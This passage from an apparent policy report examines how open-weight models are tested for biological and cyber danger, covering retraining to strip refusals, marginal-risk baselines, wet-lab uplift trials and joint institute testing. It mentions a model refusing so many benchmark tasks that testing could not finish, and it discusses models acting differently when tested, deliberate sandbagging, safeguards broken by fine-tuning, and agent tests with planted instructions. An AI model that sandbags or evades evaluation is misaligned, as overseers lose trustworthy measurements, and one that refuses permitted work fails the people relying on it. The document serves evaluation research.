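Retraining did little to improve the model's hacking ability. The original model had never refused in these tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the five cyber ranges without hints, although OpenAI classed four of them as easy. The failures were mostly in general competence, with the model misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches.

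The researchers also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for weak skill. Their fitted curve implied that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75% on the professional set. Making that many attempts is mainly practical where no one would notice them, such as when searching public code for flaws.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after retraining. The researchers judged that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. Their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

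Outside experts from SecureBio and the evaluation nonprofit METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang, reviewed the method. They read a draft and some unpublished details and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 marked most urgent. In response, it added a test of faulty procedures that the model could not have seen in training. This was more scrutiny than most releases receive, but OpenAI still chose the training method, most of the tests and the danger threshold, and it had an interest in the result.

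### Open models since gpt-oss

The finding was about one model in the summer of 2025, and both closed and open models have improved considerably since. OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave all three GPT-5.6 models that rating in both biology and cybersecurity. CAISI judged the open model GLM-5.2 to be as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model that came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. Overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but it would be surprising if the best open models were still below the level at which OpenAI began to take precautions.

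More direct evidence comes from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by only a few months on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is now even stronger at cyberattacks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of its hacking skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defences would need much longer than two weeks to catch up.

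### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI's case for release relied heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the retrained model beat R1 by 7 points on unwritten know-how. Then Kimi K2 came out during the study, and the lead shrank to about 1 point. This exposed a difficulty with the marginal-risk argument, because the release now looked safer even though gpt-oss was no less capable.

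The same thing can happen repeatedly. Suppose an assessment body objects to a release only if the model scores at least 5 points above the best open-weight model available. The best model scores 40% on a test where experts score 60%, and developers publish seven more, each 4 points better than the last.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
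| Starting point | 40% | | |
| 1 | 44% | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 48% | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 52% | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 56% | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 60% | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 64% | 4 | 24 |
| 7 | 68% | 4 | 28 |

The body never objects, even though the fifth model matches the experts and the seventh scores 28 points above the starting point. If it had kept the original baseline, it would have objected to the second release. The practical change may be larger than the difference in scores. If a project requires solving three such problems in a row, and success on each is independent, the chance of solving all three rises from about 6% to 31%.

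Measurement error makes small steps even harder to detect. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide. If two models score near 50% on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 1,200 questions for a 4-point gap to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump.

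The reply is that existing tools are the only fair baseline, because blocking a release prevents only the harm that the release would have added. If Kimi K2 gives equally good answers, an attacker who cannot get gpt-oss will download Kimi K2 instead, while hospitals and researchers lose a useful model. A fixed baseline would also penalise a developer for what its competitors had already published, and favour whoever published first.

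This is a good argument about a single decision but a much weaker policy for a series of them, because it takes every earlier release as given, including those that nobody assessed. It also covers only models that people can already download. A developer who says that a competitor will soon publish something similar is making a different and much less certain claim. Zhang adds that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

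An assessment body could report both a model's gain over existing models and its distance from a fixed danger level. The fixed level is most useful before any open model crosses it. After that, holding back the next equally capable model achieves little, and governments would do better to work on defences such as screening DNA orders.

Another flaw in OpenAI's comparison was that the researchers did not retrain the three competitors or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so the competitors' true worst case was higher than the table shows. Equal treatment would probably have made the added danger from gpt-oss look smaller and the danger from models already available look larger.

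### Three ways to underestimate a model

Weak elicitation is the most ordinary cause. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and putting the filtered biology documents back into training might have produced further gains. More training does not always help. In the charted results for virology troubleshooting, the version with its refusals removed scored 42.2%, while the fully retrained version with browsing scored 36.4%. An attacker would choose whichever version worked best, so testers should report the best score any version achieved on each test, rather than the scores of one supposedly worst-case model.

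Testers who have a model's weights can retrain it, connect their own tools and run as many attempts as they can pay for, but they still have to choose among many methods. Casper and colleagues note that a safeguard can withstand one kind of modification and fail against another, and that results depend on technical settings. No standard set of attacks exists yet. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues offer free software that measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are removed. They found that this increase was greater in larger models of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

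A model may also recognise a test, because a simulated computer network or an exam-like question can look different from ordinary work. It may then behave more cautiously than it would with a real attacker. Testers who have only an interface can make the test more realistic and compare answers. Those with the weights can also look for internal activity that appears in obvious tests but not in ordinary use, suppress it and run the test again. A higher score suggests that the model underperformed the first time, but a lower score is hard to interpret because suppressing the activity may have damaged the model.

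Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to rule out. A model could learn it in training, or a developer could build it in to pass an assessment. Retraining is the best available check. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually changes only a thin layer of a model's behaviour and leaves its underlying abilities in place, so a little further training brings them back. If a model's score rises sharply after a handful of worked examples, too few to teach the subject, it almost certainly had the ability before.

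Training by reward is less reliable for this purpose because it can strengthen only the answers that a model sometimes gives, not abilities it never shows. OpenAI relied mainly on rewards, but for hacking it also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model. The lack of improvement is mild evidence that gpt-oss had little hidden ability.

Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang proposes that testers state in advance which attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's result would then be "below High for a skilled group with a few million dollars", which is narrower than "below High" and which others could check.

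### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Safeguards that survived retraining would make the worst case less severe. Most attempts to build them add a defence after the main training. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have consistently broken such defences within several hundred steps of retraining, although the inventors often claim resistance to thousands of examples. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

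Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works better. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about dual-use biology. They used a keyword list to find suspect documents and, for one model, a second program to restore some of the harmless ones. The stricter filter removed about 8% of documents from the main training phase. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated subjects. They stayed weak on those questions through 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

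That attack was small compared with what OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could attempt. It took 17 hours on two chips, which might cost about $100 to rent. A group with a million dollars could spend ten thousand times as much, and nobody has shown that filtering would withstand an attack of that size.

The filtered models also did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool would. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could also read the passage, so a model may add little in such cases.

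The evidence on filtering from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the model's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology-related datasets. Yet in a comparison with o4-mini, a closed model for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction, gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as one would expect from its general ability. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of filtering depends on how developers do it, and that removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. Filtering may be least useful for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The small effect of Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that expectation.

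### What an outside body would need to repeat the test

Computing needs depend mainly on the size of the model. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The other figures below are rough estimates. They assume the same compression for running a model and 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a common rule of thumb, for retraining all its weights.

| | gpt-oss-120b | A model the size of Kimi K3 |
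|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 billion | nearly 3 trillion |
| Chips to run it | 1 | about 20 |
| Chips to retrain all its weights | about 24 | about 600 |

At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 600 chips cost about $500,000 for two weeks. Separate runs for biology and cybersecurity, each repeated once, would cost about $2 million, consistent with the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. Methods that train only a small added part of the model would cost much less. A specialist firm can also run a large model without retraining it. The security company Irregular hosted the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 itself for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

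Staff may be harder to find than money. The gpt-oss study has five authors, who thank about eight colleagues for specific help with training, test design, evaluation and outside review. They could also use training software and expert datasets that OpenAI had built over years. The human comparisons required another 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. A permanent team of 20 to 30, with biologists and security specialists on contract, seems a reasonable minimum for a body that tests several models a year. Without software as good as the developer's, that body would simulate a weaker attacker than OpenAI did.

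The body would also be creating the kind of model it was worried about, one retrained for biological weapons work. Such a model requires isolated computers, vetted staff, strict control of copies and a rule for deleting them. The developer's original weights need similar protection before release because they are a trade secret. Isolation would also prevent the model from browsing the internet. Testers could give it a stored copy of part of the web, but this would make the test somewhat less realistic.

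Time may be the tightest limit. The eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the promised release of its weights would barely have been enough to set up a model of that size and complete one serious training run. An assessment body could save time by having the developer retrain the model and then running the tests itself, provided its own experts had approved the training plan and could inspect the records.

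## Laboratory trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss compared a model's written answers with those of scientists. Models overtook many specialists on such tests in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). These scores do not show that a model would help a novice, who lacks practical skills and may not know what to ask. The experts who write the test questions know the technical terms and which details matter, whereas a novice may leave out the detail that explains a failed experiment or fail to notice a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests make AI-assisted attacks by amateurs plausible but are not strong evidence for them, and that physical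 trials are probably needed to settle the question.

An uplift trial measures what a person and a model achieve together. Researchers recruit people with similar experience, randomly choose who may use AI, and give everyone the same tasks. Those without AI can still use the internet. The two groups should be alike in talent and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

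### How the 2025 trial worked

The nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, who were mostly undergraduates. About half were studying a biological science, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

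An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automated filters that normally block hazardous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

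The five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence and involved only a harmless virus. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. The organisers gave them goals, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

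### What the participants achieved

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
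| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among the 128 who attended regularly. The result for regular attendees is weaker evidence than it appears, because the people who drop out may differ between the groups and the researchers tested several tasks, which raises the odds that one will stand out by chance.

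Hong and colleagues added the pooled estimate after seeing that few people had finished. It combines all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models therefore probably helped somewhat, mostly by getting people started.

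### What nine successes can rule out

The two groups had only nine successes between them, so one or two more in either group would have changed the ratio considerably. The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers calculated that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the benefit 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect it 73% of the time. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% by the usual two-sided test.

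The trial gives better evidence about the absolute success rate. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which puts the group's true rate between about 1% and 13%. Many experts had expected a rate above this range. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, and the median among virologists was 40%. An assessment body could therefore have reported with some confidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a quarter of such novices to complete the work in eight weeks, but it could not have reported that the models made no difference.

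The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. If a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, their median would rise to 0.7%. These estimates are informed guesses, but they show how an assessment body could agree in advance on what a given result would mean.

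### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The benefit may have been small because text cannot teach manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the quickest way to show what has gone wrong. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

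A third explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with a planning step done on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, but according to the notebooks, only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of those with a workable plan, compared with 21% of the original 56. People who plan well may also be better at lab work, so the higher figure probably overstates how the others would have done with a workable plan. Even so, mistaken advice explains part of the result, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

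This makes the trial a poor guide to current models. The forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of 7% in the AI group, but they had not seen the reanalysis, and their forecast now looks low. But the gap between advice and bench work remains. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

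A trial confined to computer work found a clear benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a collaboration that included Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices sets of biology questions and coding tasks. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, but the two groups did about equally well on a set of long virology questions. Together, the two trials suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal with knowledge and planning but much less with carrying out a plan.

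### Which attackers the participants represent

The trial's participants were better placed than a real novice on some of the six attributes Zhang uses to describe an attacker, and worse on others.

| Attribute | Trial participants | A real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | four hours of AI training, ordinary chat tools | might have long practice or a retrained model |
| Knowledge of biology | little or no laboratory experience | might be a trained scientist |
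| Organisation | worked alone, with messaging blocked | might belong to a team |
| Facilities | a fully equipped laboratory | would have to find or build one |
| Money | free materials and hourly pay | would have to pay, and avoid notice |
| Time | 156 hours, no study at home | might have months or years |

Developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Microsoft distinguishes people with a doctorate from those with a general science education, and several companies describe no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had largely published no such policies, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

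The discussion post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will make experts dangerous first. A trained biologist needs less help and is better at spotting bad advice, so a null result for novices is weak evidence about experts. The case for studying novices is that there are vastly more of them, and that a model that made them competent would remove the main barrier that now protects everyone. An assessment body would want evidence on both groups, but trials with experts are much harder to run. METR points out that experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and such studies need stricter oversight.

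### Trials, automated tests and expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. Unlike a fixed set of questions, red-teaming lets them follow up on promising answers and judge whether a plan is sound. Zhang notes that the results depend heavily on which experts take part and what resources they have.

| | Automated tests | Expert red-teaming | Novice trials |
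|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | the model's answers | what specialists can draw out of the model | what people achieve with and without it |
| Main strength | anyone can repeat it on every new model | finds dangers nobody wrote a question for | closest to real use |
| Main weakness | leaves out the user and the physical work | hard to repeat or compare | slow, with few successes to count |

Each method also provides a different kind of evidence. A low score on an automated test that elicited a model's abilities well used to be fairly good evidence that the model was safe in this respect. Now that models outscore experts, these tests rarely provide such evidence, and red-teaming seldom does either. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, even after extensive evaluation.

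Automated tests are becoming more like bench work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. The tasks test some of the judgement that earlier quizzes missed, but they still don't involve a person doing the lab work.

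### Money, review and time

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, compares this with the estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million it took to create two leading biology question sets. Staff time was a tighter limit than money, since four people worked on the trial full time for over a year. Later trials should be quicker to prepare, and adding another model to an existing trial costs little.

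An independent ethics board approved the study, and all participants gave written consent and completed safety training. A separate advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed whether publication would be risky, and authorised it. Two funders, one of them the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on that board. The funders had no authority over the study's design, but an international body would do better to keep the industry off the board that authorises publication.

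Trial results go out of date quickly because models change faster than people can complete laboratory work. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running, and nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using the results to check what the automated tests mean, so that developers can rely on those tests between trials. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. METR acknowledges that this assumption fails for releases that cannot be reversed, which include every open-weight model.

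The short lag between closed and open models could partly solve this problem. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability, and found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of its dangerous biology prompts. A trial that uses the best closed models with their filters off, as Active Site's did, therefore previews what anyone will soon be able to download. For the results to be useful before an equivalent open-weight model appears, an eight-week trial would have to start as soon as the closed model was ready and report within about two months of its last session. A standing team could do this, but only if the closed models' developers cooperated.

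### Biological design models

A biological design model learns mainly from data on DNA, proteins or other molecules. It predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes a new one. Drug and vaccine researchers use these models widely. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that researchers have already used these models to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

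A novice trial is the wrong test for a model whose output most novices could not use, because it would find no uplift however powerful the model was. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that some biological AI tools could make deadlier attacks possible without making attacks easier to carry out. Testers need to know whether the model's designs work and how much time they save a trained scientist. They can check the model's predictions against experimental results it was not trained on, and have laboratories make and test harmless designs.

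The division between language models and biological AI tools is becoming less clear. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on language models can manage the first steps of using these tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. If agents also become good at the later steps, it will be worth running trials in which novices use agents with these tools.

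Few design models have any protection against misuse. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* surveyed more than 360 biology models in 2025 and found safeguards on fewer than 3%. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* later covered 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards on 3.2%. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models. Excluding those, the share was 1.4%. Language models extracted most of the data, and staff manually checked the entries that reported safeguards, so the survey may have missed some. Even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be small. The most common protections for specialised models are extra safety training and the removal of dangerous sequences from the training data.

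The claim that many of the most hazardous tools are fully open comes from a different study, the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*). According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they placed 13 in the group of highest concern and another 15 in a group that needs case-by-case review. The often quoted figure of 61.5% fully open is eight of those 13 tools. Because the researchers selected the 57 for their advanced abilities, the 23% share in the highest-concern group does not apply to biology tools in general. The eight open tools still matter because nobody can withdraw them.

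Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Guerra was more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' proprietary ones. Universities produce most of the publicly documented models, and many of these models are too small to be covered by rules based on computing power.

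### What an international body could do itself

An assessment body could retrain every leading open-weight model to remove its refusals, then run automated tests on it. It could also keep a register of biological design models. RAND is developing something similar, an observatory that will search for new tools automatically, use a language model to sort them and pass the worrying ones to experts. Summaries will be public, but only trusted governments will see the details. Such a register needs little laboratory space, and an international body would be more likely than an American research organisation to get information from developers in dozens of countries.

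It would be better for the body to commission novice trials than to run them itself, because ethics approval and laboratory safety rules are set nationally, and universities and nonprofits already have laboratories. The body could write one protocol, fix the measures of success in advance and pay teams in several countries to follow it. Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost about $4 million. If laboratories in China and the United States obtained similar results from the same protocol, both governments would find them hard to dismiss. Pooling participants across trials would also help make up for the small number who succeed. The body could commission expert red-teaming in the same way, using vetted specialists who all work from the same description of the attacker they are to imitate.

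Only national laboratories that already have the clearances and containment should run trials in which experts attempt work close to real weapons, or test whether a hazardous design would function. An international body that did this work would produce dangerous knowledge and share it among staff from rival states. It could instead review the methods and a restricted summary of the results, and it should report lower confidence in findings whose underlying data it had not seen.

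## Joint testing by the international network of AI institutes

Rival governments can accept one another's findings only if their laboratories can run the same test and get the same result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has worked on this problem since November 2024. Its ten members are government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint exercises, mostly on open-weight models. The exercises measured how much competent laboratories can disagree and identified many of the reasons, but they were too limited to settle whether those models were dangerous.

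### Members and powers

The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first chair was the American institute, according to NIST, the US standards agency that the institute is part of. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported that members confirmed a new name and a narrower focus on measurement at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain is coordinating the work in 2026. The network's founding *Mission Statement* lists what members intend to do within their existing mandates, including joint tests and sharing results, but it creates no legal duties. The network cannot make a developer hand over a model, and no government has to act on its findings.

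China is not a member of the network, and American officials would probably resist its joining. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of US participation. Chinese scientists do meet the institutes' staff elsewhere. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as staff from the British, French, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes, all acting as individuals. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) also had contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese government research academy. One of its research priorities is testing open-weight models before release, including by worst-case fine-tuning. Scientists on both sides therefore agree that such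 testing is important, but they have no joint body to carry it out.

The American position is less clear. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compiled each member's role in the three exercises. American staff ran models in the first, contributed only to the analysis of the second and took no part in the third. The United States still hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network still listed it as a member in July 2026. It went on testing models with Britain alone, including Kimi K3. This fits the policy of favouring cooperation among like-minded countries, described in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) states that the United States "withdrew from joint testing commitments", but it gives no date, and the evidence supports only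 a narrower claim.

The other members have not kept up joint testing either. Adan and colleagues looked for exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025.

### The pilot on Llama 3.1, November 2024

American, British and Singaporean teams began with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages and found it much weaker in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. Arithmetic and reading were easy for a model of this kind, but the teams wanted to study the testing process rather than the model.

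| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Arithmetic, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

For the arithmetic test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the program fails to extract it or the model reaches the length limit before writing it down.

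The remaining gap of 1.6 points between Britain and the United States amounts to about 21 of the test's 1,319 questions. Both teams published margins of error of roughly half a point, but those margins mostly reflect chance in which questions the test includes, and both teams used the same questions. The British team used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

The reading scores differed because the teams put in different amounts of effort. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, while the Singaporean team gave basic instructions and four examples. The scores spanned 9.4 points, more than the 7.8 points that separated Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. No team had made a mistake, but a treaty that placed duties on every model scoring 80 or more would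 have covered Llama on the American result and exempted it on the other two.

### Ten languages, February 2025

The second exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, on harmful requests in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third model graded the answers, and people from the member institutes then regraded them in the languages they knew. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with safety rates within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

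Translation made it hard to tell whether a model was less safe in another language or had received a different question. Some prompts kept English names or referred to Japanese media figures. Grading added more uncertainty. According to Adan and colleagues, the grading model disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, reaching 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. Some human graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, so the human grades were also imperfect.

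Britain led a separate strand on hacking and ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level puzzles, and on a benchmark that France had built for its own use. This time members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same British software, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says this saved time that teams would otherwise have spent reconciling their results. It also warns against treating the results as a judgement on whether any model is fit for release.

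Language still affects newer models. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, gave seven AI agents the same tasks in English and ten other languages, with three tries at each task. The share of tasks the agents solved was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower outside English, and the gap was no smaller for larger models. Testers who want to know the most a model can do for an attacker should therefore test it in its strongest language, because the attacker can choose the language too.

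### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. In the strand on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model behaved safely in 33 to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight model in 14 to 35%.

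With 156 tasks and a single run, each of these percentages has a margin of error of up to about 8 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The measure also did not separate unsafe behavior from incompetence. An agent failed an innocent task if it refused or could not use the tools, and such breakdowns affected about 30% of innocent tasks in English. A more capable agent could therefore appear safer without being more careful.

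Two other models graded the agents' work. One model's grades differed from those of human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The effect on a score depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose a model's grades differ from human grades on 36 of 156 tasks, or 23%. If the model is too lenient on half of those tasks and too strict on the other half, the score stays the same. If it passes 30 tasks that human graders failed and fails only 6 that they passed, the score rises by 15 percentage points. The grading models in this exercise were mostly too lenient, though both were stricter than human graders in Mandarin.

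In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on 79 mostly easier InterCode puzzles. They started from a common set-up and varied one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, although UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens. The models also encountered faults in the test computers, such as missing files, on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These faults may have lowered the scores, although there were other ways to solve the tasks.

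Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, affected only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues suggest this was because other settings already restricted the other model to likelier words. Two laboratories that use the same temperature can therefore still be running the model differently if their other settings don't match. The full report calls the affected model E, but UK AISI's summary calls it F, so one of them has the labels reversed.

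Chance can also change a score substantially. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles on some of its ten attempts but not on others. If its chances of success on those 45 were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two laboratories that each ran every puzzle once could easily get scores about 10 points apart. With ten runs each, that difference would shrink to about 3 points.

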